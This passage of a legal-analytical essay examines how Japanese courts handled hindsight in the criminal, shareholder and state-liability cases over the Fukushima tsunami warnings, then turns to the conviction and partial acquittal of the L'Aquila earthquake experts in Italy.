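The designated attorneys claimed that the executives had known more, and earlier. A senior TEPCO manager had told prosecutors that those at a meeting on 16 February 2008 agreed to adopt the Long-Term Evaluation. Both courts doubted him. The slides for that meeting proposed raising the assumed tsunami to "7.7 metres or more", but the minutes record no discussion of the proposal, and in May a TEPCO engineer was still telling other companies that the policy was undecided.

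Records from the time are usually more reliable evidence than later memories, but minutes are useful only if they include what mattered. The victims' lawyers, who took part in the trial alongside the designated attorneys, alleged in December 2018 that TEPCO routinely kept mentions of tsunamis out of the minutes of these meetings.

### The "realistic possibility" test

The attorneys listed four kinds of protective work: a sea wall, barriers at building openings, watertight doors around vital equipment, and backup cooling equipment on high ground. They did not claim that TEPCO could have finished all of it by March 2011, so the only precaution at issue was shutting the plant down until the work was complete.

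The District Court asked how strong the evidence of danger had to be before the criminal law could require a shutdown. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity, and it would have had to convince local governments, regulators and a neighbouring utility that stopping the reactors was necessary. The judges also considered what society expected of a reactor at the time, and took the regulations and review guidelines as the best record of those expectations. They concluded that the law had required protection against reasonably predictable natural disasters, not absolute safety. A tsunami above 10 metres would count as reasonably predictable only if the evidence for it was reliable and specific enough.

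The Tokyo High Court asked whether the available information would have made the people running the plant recognise a "realistic possibility" of such a tsunami. The judges attached no percentage to this phrase. The test depends on how good the grounds for expecting harm are, and a danger that experts merely cannot rule out does not meet it.

The judges accepted that nobody could ignore the Long-Term Evaluation, but found that it did not meet their standard. In their view, the Headquarters had not given convincing reasons for its conclusion, and had included the sea off Fukushima mainly because it could not rule it out. Several published papers described differences in the seabed between the northern and southern parts of the trench, and the Headquarters had not answered them. It had also given its own evaluation low grades. Other public bodies had not acted on the evaluation. The government's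 Central Disaster Management Council left the earthquake out of its planning in 2006, and the nuclear regulator filed the revised evaluation as "reference information" in 2009. No other utility had stopped a reactor because of the evaluation.

The 2008 tsunami calculation did not help the prosecution, because it was no more reliable than the assumption behind it. The judges thought it even added to the uncertainty, because engineers had taken a method meant to find the worst variation of a fault supported by the historical record and applied it to a fault that might not exist. The judges also noted that an earlier TEPCO study had put the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres slightly below 1 in 100,000.

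All these reasons rest on material from before March 2011, so this part of the judgment follows the ex ante standard for foreseeability. The problem also differed from the one in the JR West case, where speeding on a curve was obviously dangerous and the doubt was about which curve. TEPCO's executives had an estimate of the tsunami height at a particular site, but it was unclear whether the estimate was credible.

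The test is incomplete, however, because a possibility too uncertain to justify a shutdown might still justify a more modest precaution, such as watertight doors. The High Court never said how strong the grounds for requiring the doors had to be, because it rejected that part of the case for lack of proof that they would have worked.

In his 2023 commentary, Maeda calls the prosecution a borderline case but finds the acquittal persuasive. He argues that a court cannot use the probability of an earthquake alone to decide when a duty arises. It must weigh the value of the activity, the harm it might do, how foreseeable that harm was and how much care people demand. He says this balance changes with the public's sense of right and wrong. That could reintroduce hindsight, since the accident changed what people demand of a reactor. The District Court guarded against this by asking what society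 expected up to early March 2011.

### Four arguments the High Court rejected as hindsight

In their closing argument at the trial, the attorneys said that the four kinds of work together would have prevented the accident. They relied on a witness who thought this was not physically impossible, and they could point to simulations in which an ideally built sea wall kept out much of the water. The High Court replied that nobody could have planned such a wall without knowing that this particular earthquake was coming. It found no sign that anyone had the knowledge to design these defences beforehand, and held that the argument relied on information obtained only afterwards. When the judges later explained why the District Court had not needed to discuss the works, they used the word *atojie* (hindsight).

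The charge of hindsight is clearly right for the ideal wall but less convincing for watertight doors, and some of the contrary evidence is in the High Court's own judgment. In 2006 the regulator had asked operators to think about tsunamis higher than their plants were designed for. In April 2007 TEPCO answered that it was considering making pump motors watertight. The work stalled after an earthquake that July damaged another of its plants and took up its engineers' time. People at TEPCO had thought of keeping water out of equipment years before the disaster. They had no design that would withstand the 2011 wave, but that is a question of causation, and calling the whole proposal hindsight confuses it with the question of whether anyone had thought of the measure beforehand.

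The second argument was that events had proved the Long-Term Evaluation right. The judges answered that a forecast can come true without having had good grounds when experts made it. They added that this forecast had matched the event only in part. In 2011 six regions ruptured together in a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, a combination that the Headquarters had not considered.

Wittlin and Sanchirico argue that an outcome can sometimes be evidence that the people who predicted it knew something. The outcome adds little evidence here, because the court could read the Headquarters' reasons and hear members of its committees explain them.

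Third, the attorneys argued that the regulator and the other utilities had also handled the Long-Term Evaluation badly, so their inaction did not excuse TEPCO. The court dismissed this as reasoning backwards from the result. This is the weakest of its four answers, because someone could have made the same criticism in 2010. The Central Disaster Management Council had excluded earthquakes that were not known to have recurred, because they probably had long intervals between them and were unlikely to happen soon. That may be a sensible way to plan for towns, but it is a poor reason to leave an earthquake out of a reactor's safety review, since the reactor guidelines issued the same year as the Council's decision required attention to extremely rare tsunamis.

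According to the victims' lawyers, even a defence expert, Nobuo Shuto, testified that the council's choice had greatly disappointed him. He testified after the disaster, so hindsight may have affected his memory. But if courts treat every criticism of an industry's habits as hindsight, they can never find a habit careless when the whole industry shares it.

The fourth passage is the most explicit. The attorneys argued that after July 2008 the executives should have kept themselves informed about the study they had commissioned. They said that by 7 December 2010 the Society's experts had in effect settled on placing an earthquake like that of 1677 off Fukushima. TEPCO already had a calculation of 13.6 metres on that basis. The High Court asked what further inquiry would have achieved if one excluded "bias from hindsight" and considered only what people knew at the time. It found no proof of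 a concrete way in which such inquiries would have prevented the accident.

This framing is right, because the ex ante standard covers what the accused could have found out. But the attorneys' point doesn't depend on hindsight, since the calculation dates from December 2010, before the tsunami, and its result of 13.6 metres is well above 10. The court's better answer was that the calculation had replaced a complicated model of the fault with a simpler one, and that on 2 March 2011 the Society's committee had still not agreed how to handle such models. With three months left, only a prompt shutdown could have helped, so the attorneys had to show that an unfinished study was enough to require one.

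### Later knowledge in the court's own reasoning

Judges who say they are excluding hindsight may not succeed, since most instructions and warnings did little in the experiments. It is more useful to check whether they applied the same rule to both sides. The High Court excluded later material that would have helped the prosecution, such as a study that reached TEPCO on 28 March 2011 and put the chance of a wave above 10 metres about ten times higher than previously estimated. But it used later material that helped the defence.

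The most important example concerns the sea wall. After the disaster, TEPCO's engineers reconstructed the real tsunami, and the judges compared it with the one in the 2008 calculation. Wall heights in the table are measured from the same reference level as the 10-metre ground.

| | Tsunami in the 2008 calculation | Tsunami of 11 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Main direction of flooding | From the south | From the east |
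| Wall in front of reactors 1 to 4 | Not needed | Needed |
| Wall on one part of the southern side | 17.5 metres | About 24 metres |
| Depth of water at the turbine buildings | About 1 metre with no wall | 4 to 5 metres or more, even with walls built for the 2008 calculation |

The court concluded that nobody had proved that walls built for the calculated tsunami would have stopped the real one. It concluded the same about watertight doors, which are designed to withstand an expected depth of water. The water pressure at the foot of a door is five times as high in five metres of water as in one metre, and debris adds to the force.

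A court has to use later knowledge in this way to decide causation. To keep hindsight out, it should base the wall's design on what engineers knew beforehand and then test that design against what happened. The High Court broadly did so.

Which wall TEPCO would have built is more debatable. The judges assumed a wall that followed the simulation exactly and left the front of the reactors open. But the wall in the April 2008 calculation enclosed the site, and the victims' lawyers argued that TEPCO could have finished a wall across the front before the disaster. A careful engineer might have wanted a front wall, knowing that a model can be wrong about direction, though it would be hindsight to insist on one because the water came from the east.

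The court had no final design to test, because TEPCO had never made one. In a criminal trial, uncertainty about whether a measure would have worked favours the accused, even if they caused that uncertainty. In 2015, after prosecutors had again declined to bring charges, lawyers for the people who had filed the criminal complaint called it fatalism to excuse people who took no measures on the ground that no measure would have worked. Their objection is fair as a point about incentives, but a court can't answer it by convicting executives for deaths that their failure to act may not have caused.

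The judges used the same evidence as a further reason to reject the attorneys' demand for a shutdown. They said the attorneys wanted TEPCO to close the plant during the construction of works that, as it turned out, would not have stopped the real tsunami and so would not have prevented the accident.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. A shutdown is meant to protect people while the defences are missing. If TEPCO had had a duty to shut down, the reactors would have been off on 11 March 2011, whatever the quality of the unfinished walls. The High Court had itself approved the District Court's focus on shutdown, which the District Court regarded as the only way to avoid the accident. Nobody deciding in 2008 whether to close the plant could have known that the walls would face a larger wave from another direction.

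The remark can be read more sympathetically as a point about causation. If the walls were inadequate, a company that built them quickly and restarted its reactors would have had the accident, while a slower one would have escaped it because its reactors were still shut down. The shutdown would then have saved people only by a coincidence of timing. That is a serious objection to blaming the deaths on the failure to shut down, but it does not show that there was no duty to shut down beforehand. The acquittal did not depend on the remark, since the judges had already found that the executives could not foresee enough to owe that duty.

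The District Court had raised a different difficulty with shutdown. According to the attorneys, TEPCO would also have needed to keep the reactor vessels full of water to be sure of avoiding the accident. The judges said that this idea came from knowledge gained after the earthquake, and that carrying it out would have been technically difficult at the time.

The High Court also drew on a later edition of the Long-Term Evaluation, which the Headquarters published in February 2019. The attorneys had raised it first, arguing that it confirmed the original view because the Headquarters still held that a tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench. The judges quoted other passages, in which the Headquarters wrote that the mechanism of these earthquakes was still poorly understood and called for more surveys of the seabed. They thought this showed the limits of the 2002 evaluation.

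They were entitled to answer an argument that the other side had made. If experts do not understand something in 2019, they probably did not understand it in 2002 either, whereas what they have learned by 2019 is little evidence of what they knew earlier. But the inference helps the defence little. The executives needed to know only whether a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima was a realistic danger, not how such earthquakes work, and not knowing the mechanism is no evidence that the danger was unrealistic. The judges then held that later agreement with events could not support the evaluation, so they would have been more consistent if they had ignored the 2019 edition.

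The judges' reasoning about layered defences, the barriers that still protect a plant when water gets past the first one, has a similar problem. They thought that designing these defences properly required methods like those in a standard that the Atomic Energy Society of Japan issued after the disaster. They were therefore judging the options of 2008 by what experts now consider a complete job. An operator can strengthen a door without a complete method, and the attorneys argued that TEPCO could have started with the easiest work. The court's stronger argument was that the attorneys had not shown which deaths or injuries any single improvement would have prevented.

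### The designated attorneys' replies

The attorneys' best legal argument was that the executives had to stop the plant first and then build the defences. They said the law does not permit the danger of running a reactor without the necessary protection. If the executives could foresee enough to have a duty to build the defences, they could foresee enough to have a duty to stop the plant until the defences were ready. A driver with good reason to suspect her brakes must have them repaired, and the heavy burden of leaving the car at home does not entitle her to keep driving for three years.

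The High Court answered that the attorneys had made shutdown the central issue before the trial began, and that closing a power station is a grave step that needs strong grounds. Both points are sound, but together they mean that the longer an executive waits, the stronger the evidence a prosecutor needs, because the remaining precautions become more drastic. TEPCO could have started with cheaper work in the summer of 2008, but by March 2011 only a shutdown could have helped.

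In a 2025 commentary, Maeda describes the attorneys' approach as a form of the unease theory. That seems unfair, because they had more than a vague fear. They relied on a government body's assessment and on a calculation for one site that gave a tsunami height to three decimal places, though that precision was partly illusory.

They also argued that the Long-Term Evaluation was the state's official view, and that judges should accept it unless they had a special reason to doubt it. The High Court refused, correctly for a criminal trial, because this would have made the defendants prove the evaluation wrong. In 2022, other Tokyo judges hearing a civil claim had called the evaluation "scientifically credible", but a higher court overturned their ruling in 2025, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports.

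The attorneys said that the region's low grade, a C, meant only that nobody could tell where along the trench the next earthquake would strike. They were partly right, but the Headquarters had cited a shortage of data too. A low grade also means that the true danger could be greater than the estimate, but the judges read it only as a reason for doubt.

The expert surveys also gave the attorneys some support. The High Court discounted them because individual answers varied widely, the respondents may have understood the question differently, and the committee had not followed the procedure that American specialists recommend for collecting expert opinion. It concluded that the averages did not prove that seismologists generally accepted the evaluation. But general acceptance is a high standard for a warning. An operator has reason to take the possibility of a dangerous earthquake off a nuclear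 plant seriously when experts are split almost evenly on whether one can happen. The weights do not measure how often such an earthquake would occur, though, and it could be possible but very rare.

The attorneys argued that Muto had accepted his subordinates' low opinion of the evaluation without checking it. The judges found that he had questioned them as closely as his position required, and that in a large company he could leave the first assessment to the responsible department. Sending the question to outside specialists also seems a reasonable response to conflicting advice. How reasonable it was depends partly on how independent the specialists were. The victims' lawyers said that most members of the Society's tsunami committee worked for power companies or had ties to them, and that the companies paid for the committee's work.

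Finally, the attorneys argued that the JR West decision could not protect TEPCO's executives, who had taken no protective measures against a natural danger within their own responsibility. JR West had at least been installing its automatic train stops line by line. The High Court replied that TEPCO had made calculations, consulted experts and searched for traces of old tsunamis along the Fukushima coast. Those were real inquiries, but none of them would have kept water out, and the court did not explain why waiting for the Society's answer justified taking no physical measures in the meantime. Its acquittal on this point rests on the lack of proof that smaller measures would have saved anyone.

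### The Supreme Court's narrower review

The Supreme Court of Japan reviewed whether the High Court's conclusions were unreasonable, without deciding the facts afresh. All the judges agreed that the conclusions were not unreasonable. They repeated the main reasons for doubting the Long-Term Evaluation: it lacked positive support that people would generally accept, its authors had graded it low, and public bodies had not fully adopted it.

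They did not mention hindsight, the comparison of the two tsunamis or the 2019 edition. They called the High Court's decision appropriate, including its legal assessment, but this general approval does not make that court's remarks on hindsight binding on later courts. Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittal on the charge as it stood, although he thought prosecutors might have had an arguable case over TEPCO's failure to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government.

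## The same tsunami warnings before civil courts

Civil judges weighed the same warnings and came to opposite conclusions. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen. Six months later, criminal judges upheld the acquittal of three of the four, which The Standard described as at odds with the civil ruling (*Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima*). In June 2025 other civil judges ruled in the executives' favor. All these judges knew about the meltdowns and had much the same documents, so the cases offer a rough natural comparison.

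### The shareholders' suit

TEPCO shareholders sued on the company's behalf, so any money would have gone to TEPCO, not to evacuees. They claimed 22 trillion yen, later raised to 23.4 trillion, from five directors, including the three men in the criminal trial and the former president Masataka Shimizu. They argued that the directors had breached their duty of care to the company and owed it the cost of the accident.

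The District Court found the Long-Term Evaluation credible and held that the directors could have recognised the danger and should have ordered protection promptly. It thought watertight doors and rooms could have been finished in about two years, and Muto had seen the 2008 tsunami calculation two years and nine months before the disaster. The fifth director was not held liable. According to the Tokyo High Court's summary of the ruling on appeal, the District Court found that he too had failed in his duty, but only from about July 2010, and was not satisfied that an order given then would have prevented the accident.

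The award consisted of 1.6 trillion yen for decommissioning and contaminated water, 7.1 trillion for compensation and 4.6 trillion for decontamination. On 6 June 2025 the High Court overturned the award and dismissed the whole claim. The Supreme Court does not appear to have published a ruling in the suit by early December 2026.

### How the High Court arrived at a shutdown

The High Court first found that the shareholders did not have to show the directors could have foreseen a wave as large as the real one. It was enough if the directors could have foreseen a tsunami even slightly higher than the 10-metre ground, because the plant had no defences above that level and about a metre of water could cut off all its power. The size of the 2011 wave therefore did not matter to foreseeability.

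The judges then asked how strong the grounds for expecting such a wave had to be. They reasoned that a duty to order defences promptly makes sense only if the wave could come at any time. But then running the reactors during the years of construction would mean accepting that the accident could happen, since no one could scientifically rule out a tsunami before the work was finished. The directors would therefore have had to shut the plant down. The judges concluded that the warning had to be reliable enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected, including people who cared most about the electricity supply.

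A shutdown would have been expensive. The same calculation showed water reaching the main buildings of TEPCO's neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, so the judges thought that plant would have had to close too. Together the two plants produced electricity equivalent to about 23% of demand in TEPCO's area. Nuclear fuel cost 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.9 to 11.2 yen for thermal plant fuel. The judges found the Long-Term Evaluation too weak to justify these consequences.

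The first step is the weakest. As in the criminal case, a danger too uncertain to justify a shutdown might still have justified building defences. Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant south of Fukushima, took this middle course. In August 2008 its management agreed to study defences based on the Long-Term Evaluation. When its staff heard that TEPCO meant to wait for more research, some asked whether it was all right to put things off, but the company went along with TEPCO's plan for the official safety review. It still carried out tsunami works between December 2008 and September 2009, including an embankment, watertight doors and flood shutters.

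The High Court answered that Japan Atomic Power had acted for reasons other than concretely foreseeing an accident, and that its watertight works were inadequate because nobody had worked out what they had to withstand. Both points may be right, but the example still shows that a company could take the warning seriously enough to build protective works without stopping a reactor.

The High Court also rejected the claim that watertight doors alone would have been enough. Before the accident, engineers protected nuclear plants by keeping the sea off the site, and used watertight doors only as a supplement. The judges said that TEPCO, facing a wave three to five metres above the ground, would have planned walls or breakwaters. Slides for a TEPCO management meeting in February 2008 did propose strengthening doors and sealing openings, but against a wave of 7.7 metres. A wave of that height would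 have reached the seaward pumps but not the main buildings.

Unlike the criminal judges, these judges did not name hindsight bias. They mostly relied on the scientific knowledge and social expectations that existed before the accident. However, the 2025 judges found the warning insufficient partly because of the study that reached TEPCO after the disaster, which the criminal judges had excluded. The directors could not have read this study before the accident, and its estimate of the danger was higher than the earlier one, so it is hard to see how it helped their case.

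### The Supreme Court on the state's liability

On 17 June 2022, a month before the District Court's award, the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state did not have to pay evacuees for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant.

The evacuees argued that the economy minister should have used his power to order safety measures. One of the lower courts had agreed, finding that by the end of 2002 he could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site, and that he should have acted by the end of 2006. It did not require the evacuees to prove that an order would have worked. Because they had named reasonably specific measures and the state had not shown that these would have failed, the court inferred that an order would have prevented the accident.

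The Supreme Court majority left foreseeability undecided. It assumed that the minister had given the order and concluded that TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall designed for the wave in the 2008 calculation, since Japanese practice was to keep water off the site. The real wave was larger and also came from the east, so such a wall would probably have let in a great deal of water, and much the same accident might well have happened.

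The dispute is over what TEPCO would have built, a question that comes before the comparison of the two waves. In a parallel case decided the same day, the lower court had thought that engineers who found the wall difficult to build would have added watertight protection. The majority replied that TEPCO's staff had only mentioned difficulties, had never concluded that a wall was impossible, and would more likely have kept looking for ways to build one.

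Justice Hiroyuki Kanno (菅野博之), who voted with the majority, dealt with hindsight most directly. He wrote that the case for combining walls with other protection came from the lessons of the accident, and that he saw no sign that experts had seriously discussed it before. He compared the case to a rail crash that a safety device would have prevented. In his view, there would be no liability if other railways had not yet fitted the device and no law required it. This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about JR West's curve. Kanno also wrote that, "looking back now", he felt TEPCO and the state had moved far too slowly, but he did not base liability on this.

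Justice Koichi Kusano, also in the majority, considered a different hypothetical, in which the earthquake was only as large as the Long-Term Evaluation predicted. If the unprotected plant would have failed even then, he thought it might be fair to hold the state liable for that much of the damage. He examined each reactor and concluded that a meltdown would probably not have happened. The weaker shaking would have left the outside power lines intact, and most of the electrical equipment would have stayed dry or recovered in time.

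Part of this result depended on luck that nobody deciding in 2006 could have relied on. Reactor 3 was drawing power through reactor 2 that day because its own supply was under repair, and reactor 4 had no fuel in its core. Kusano admitted that these coincidences made him shudder. He added that a defence resting on them could be a strong reason to find that the state had breached its duty.

### Justice Miura's dissent

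Justice Mamoru Miura (三浦守) would have held the state liable. He reasoned that the safety rules were meant to prevent even extremely rare disasters, so the regulator could not wait until experts regarded a prediction as settled. In his view, it had to take into account the latest knowledge, including its uncertainties, and err on the side of safety. By that standard, the Long-Term Evaluation was a sufficient basis for action, and the minister could have known by about July 2003 that the plant needed protection.

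Miura also disagreed about the wall. The 2008 calculation showed waves of around 10 metres inside the plant's harbour. The High Court's figure for the front of reactors 1 to 4 was 9.3 metres, only 70 centimetres below the ground they stood on. Since no model of a future earthquake could be that exact, Miura thought engineers would have had to protect the eastern side too. He drew this conclusion from the calculation's figures, without needing to know where the water came from in 2011. His answer is better than the majority's, which allowed for some safety margin but still assumed that the wall would mainly protect the south-east.

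He argued for watertight protection because a wall would take years to build, and until it was finished a single flood could disable all the emergency power equipment on the lower floors. Sealing the rooms that held this equipment was quicker, and some plants in Japan and abroad had already done similar work. Once the wall was finished, the sealed rooms would still be useful as a second barrier.

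Miura argued that people could have seen the need for a second barrier before the accident. The plant's original design had assumed a wave of about 3.1 metres, and the new calculation was five times as high, so engineers had reason to doubt the new estimate too. He gave little weight to the absence of expert debate, because TEPCO had not published the calculation and outside experts could hardly discuss it. He accused the majority of basing its standard on the same neglect it was supposed to judge.

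Kanno replied that nobody before 2011 had shown watertight doors to be a reliable defence against a tsunami, so the options to consider while the wall was unfinished were a temporary shutdown or faster construction. But a precaution can be worth taking even if it isn't certain to work, and on the evidence available in 2008, sealed doors would at least have reduced the danger. Miura's argument for them as a temporary measure therefore holds up well against the charge of hindsight. His argument for a permanent second barrier is more open to that charge, because the accident has made the idea seem obvious.

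His argument that the doors would have held is weaker. He pointed out that the real wave did not seriously damage the main buildings' walls and columns, and that even their flimsy doors kept out some water. He also noted that the calculation showed almost five metres of water near one building that housed emergency power equipment. But TEPCO would have designed the doors for much shallower water across most of the site, and an ordinary safety margin may or may not have covered the difference.

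### Why the judges disagreed

The table sets out what each group of judges decided about the warning and the precaution.

| Judges | Was the warning strong enough? | Main precaution considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal courts, 2019 and 2023 | No | Shutdown | Executives acquitted |
| Supreme Court majority, 2022 | Not decided | Sea wall | State not liable |
| Justice Miura, 2022 | Yes | Sea wall and watertight protection | State liable |
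| District Court, shareholders' suit, 2022 | Yes | Watertight protection | Four executives liable |
| High Court, shareholders' suit, 2025 | No | Shutdown | Executives not liable |

The obvious explanation for a criminal acquittal alongside a civil award is the difference in standards of proof, but it became much weaker in 2025, when civil judges found the warning insufficient for largely the same reasons as the criminal courts. A prosecutor has to remove reasonable doubt, while the District Court had asked for a high degree of probability that proper orders would have prevented the accident. Proof mattered more in the suits against the state, where a lower court had in effect required the state to show that protection would have failed, and the Supreme Court refused to require this.

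The choice of precaution fits the results better. The judges who asked whether the executives should have shut the plant down found the warning too weak, while those who asked about watertight protection found it strong enough. One would expect this if a more drastic precaution requires firmer grounds. The pattern also supports Furukawa's worry that a court can choose the precaution first and then fit its finding on foreseeability to it. But it does not show whether the judges chose the precaution before they assessed the warning. A judge who already distrusted the warning might naturally have framed the case around a shutdown.

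Judges also differed in how much they trusted the warning, even when they relied on the same facts. The government's disaster council had left the predicted earthquake out of its plans. The 2025 judges held that, whatever the reason, this counted somewhat against the Long-Term Evaluation. Miura saw it as a policy decision about which areas should have to prepare disaster plans, and thought it provided little evidence about the science. The 2025 judges also gave weight to the evaluation's preface, which warned users about errors in its figures. The Cabinet Office had asked for a caution there after failing to stop publication. The judges also noted that some committee members had talked about issuing a warning when they settled disputed points about past earthquakes. But Miura thought the committee had examined the competing views properly.

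The sharpest example concerns the nuclear regulator, whose officials asked TEPCO in August 2002 to calculate the tsunami that the new evaluation implied. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and the officials settled for having him ask how the earthquake experts had reached their view. They later accepted TEPCO's plan to leave the matter to long-term research. The 2025 judges treated this acceptance as a reason to doubt that the directors could foresee the danger, though they left open whether the regulator had acted properly. Miura wrote that the regulator had accepted TEPCO's explanation almost uncritically. His reading seems fairer, because the regulator's acceptance resulted partly from TEPCO's resistance and is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the warning.

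None of these disputes depends on anything learned after March 2011. The judges disagreed about how much uncertainty justifies a nuclear operator or regulator in waiting, which is a question about values as much as evidence. Hindsight may have influenced their answers, but it isn't needed to explain why they disagreed.

### Why the comparison cannot isolate hindsight

Every judge in these cases knew the outcome, so there is no group who judged the risk without that knowledge to compare them with. Differences between the judgments therefore cannot show how much the knowledge affected them. It may have raised every judge's estimate of the danger, even among those who decided for the defendants. A judge who would have put the risk at one in a thousand in 2008 might put it at one in a hundred today and still find it too small to justify a shutdown.

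The judges could also have differed in how well they resisted the bias. The District Court may have given in to it and the High Court corrected the mistake, or the High Court may have overcorrected and demanded more certainty than a sensible director would have wanted in 2008. The results fit either account. The five sets of judgments are also far from independent observations. The judges were not assigned at random, the lawyers and legal questions varied, and later judges could read earlier judgments. The 2025 ruling came three months after the Supreme Court had ended the criminal case in the executives' favour.

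The comparison does rule out the strong claim that judges who know about a catastrophe will inevitably find someone at fault, since most of these judges did not.

The people who dealt with the warning before 2011 are the closest thing to a foresight group. Neither the other utilities nor the outside experts whom TEPCO consulted told it to stop the reactors while it waited for more research, and the 2025 judges relied heavily on this. This is useful evidence that a shutdown did not seem necessary at the time, but weaker evidence that smaller precautions seemed unnecessary, since Japan Atomic Power took some and one expert told TEPCO that it would need positive evidence to disregard the government's view. These people were also not neutral. The utilities had their own reactors to keep running, and nobody had asked them what the law required.

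The 2025 judges added that neither TEPCO's engineers nor the outsiders had felt any urgency about a wave above 10 metres. The judges based this largely on testimony given after the disaster, when witnesses who admitted to fear would have been asked why they had not acted on it.

### Is nobody liable?

Critics of the 2025 ruling believe nobody is being held accountable for the disaster. The anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) reported the ruling together with the final criminal acquittal in its *News Watch*, and asked in the headline whether TEPCO's former management was not responsible. The political party Greens Japan called the judgment unjust and pointed to the judges' own statement that a nuclear accident could lead to the collapse of the country and that operators must use the latest knowledge to prevent one.

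Courts have continued to reject suits against the state since 2022. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not it could have foreseen the tsunami, according to the Justice Ministry's summary. An official list includes that ruling among eight High Court judgments that became final in January 2026. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court also rejected a claim against the state by 221 evacuees. One of them, Akiko Morimatsu, told Xinhua that they had wanted a judgment that made the state take responsibility first.

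The High Court answered that TEPCO itself is liable. Under Japan's nuclear compensation law, an operator must pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was careless, and the law concentrates liability on the operator for that reason. By September 2021 TEPCO had agreed to pay victims about 7.1 trillion yen. The Osaka court ordered it to pay a further sum of about 90 million yen in total to some of the 221 evacuees. The shareholders' award would not have directly increased such payments, because the money was to go to the company, and four retired executives could have paid only a small fraction of the 13 trillion yen.

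Liability without fault works well for compensation, but it does less for people who want someone to admit fault, because it leaves open whether anyone did wrong. It also spreads the cost well beyond the company. Kanno noted that the state had already provided TEPCO with about 10 trillion yen for compensation and other costs. He thought it right for the public to share the burden because it had used the electricity.

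The High Court accepted that the directors bore a heavy social responsibility, but held that a vague worry is not enough to establish legal fault, however large the disaster. The judges added that, now that the accident has happened, courts should move towards a stricter duty for directors of nuclear companies, under which liability requires less concrete foreseeability. A director who receives a similar warning today could therefore be liable where these men were not. This is consistent with the ex ante standard, because a director today knows what happened at Fukushima. But the remark did not affect the result, so later courts are free to ignore it.

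## Trials in other countries: does judging from before the event always end in acquittal?

Japanese courts acquitted the JR West and TEPCO executives, but courts elsewhere have convicted defendants while claiming to judge them by what they could have known at the time. The most famous of these convictions followed an earthquake at L'Aquila in central Italy. Although the earthquake was a natural disaster and nobody accused the defendants of causing it, the case has become the standard example of hindsight bias in a courtroom. Bernstein and colleagues open their handbook chapter with it and suggest that the court, knowing the outcome, made an "overeducated guess" about what the defendants should have known.

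### L'Aquila: reassurance before an earthquake

Small earthquakes had shaken the area around L'Aquila since June 2008, none stronger than magnitude 2.9 until one reached 4.1 on 30 March 2009. The next day, six scientists and a government official met in the city as members of a national committee on major risks. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven committee members of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years each. According to Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter*, he based the verdict on how they had assessed and communicated the risk.

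Billi wrote that the experts' task was "certainly not to predict the earthquake", as UPI (2013) quoted him. In *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, Scotti went through Billi's almost 1,000 pages of reasons and found no claim that anyone could have predicted the earthquake from the earlier tremors. Bernstein and colleagues repeat a common misunderstanding when they describe the offence as a failure to warn the public of the coming earthquake. A 1992 law did, however, give the committee the job of predicting and preventing risks, and Billi held that a risk can be predictable even when the event is not. The experts knew the city's seismic history and had data on the latest tremors. If science cannot predict earthquakes, it cannot rule them out either. In Billi's view, the experts should have assessed the danger carefully and should not have left residents certain that no strong earthquake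 was coming.

Billi tried to show that the mistake could be seen on the day of the meeting. The judgment of the Tribunale di L'Aquila quotes draft minutes in which one of the scientists, Franco Barberi, called it "very improbable" that magnitudes would grow within a swarm (a long series of small earthquakes). They had grown the previous afternoon. Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist who attended as an observer, noticed this and telephoned his superior. Del Pinto testified that he said a meeting a week earlier could have named 2.8 as the maximum magnitude in the same way, and asked how anyone could know whether a magnitude 5 earthquake would come the following week.

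The superior confirmed the call, but not until February 2010, and his version is stronger than Del Pinto's. He remembered Del Pinto insisting that a strong shock could clearly signal that a stronger one was coming, and he added that events had unfortunately proved Del Pinto right. Del Pinto had only expressed a doubt, and he told the court that nobody can predict earthquakes. Billi found that the two accounts matched completely, but they differ slightly, and the difference is the kind that Fischhoff and Beyth found in people's memories of their own predictions.

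Billi also made too much of the 4.1 shock, since one jump in magnitude does not show that further jumps are likely. Barberi had also said that nobody could say whether a strong shock would come, and that a large earthquake would strike the area sooner or later. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that the meeting ruled out danger, although the interviews afterwards were much more reassuring.

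To convict, Billi also had to find that the reassurance had caused deaths. He heard relatives and friends describe how each victim had behaved during earlier tremors, whether they had heard the committee's conclusions, and what they did afterwards. Some victims had usually gone outdoors after a shock but had stopped doing so. The judgment's headings list 33 people for whom he found this link and nine for whom he did not. He excluded one elderly woman who slept near her door during tremors, because her roof fell too quickly for better information to have saved her. The method was careful, but it relied on bereaved people explaining, more than two years later, why a victim had made a decision that turned out to be fatal.

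### What the Italian appeal court changed

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It upheld only the conviction of Bernardo De Bernardinis, who had been deputy head of the civil protection agency, and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed this result a year later, as Blitz quotidiano reported.

Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, compares the two rulings. Billi had used a social science theory about how communities form shared beliefs to connect the experts' words with the victims' decisions, while the appeal court relied on ordinary generalisations from experience. Crispi also classes the relevant articles of the 1992 law as precautionary rules, not cautionary ones. In Italian legal writing, a cautionary rule prescribes a step that experience has shown to prevent a particular harm, so breaking it can amount to negligence.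 A precautionary rule requires care where science cannot yet establish the danger, and is too open-ended to serve as a standard for guilt. Crispi argues that the trial court abandoned the scientific method when it treated "risk" as what the experts had to foresee.

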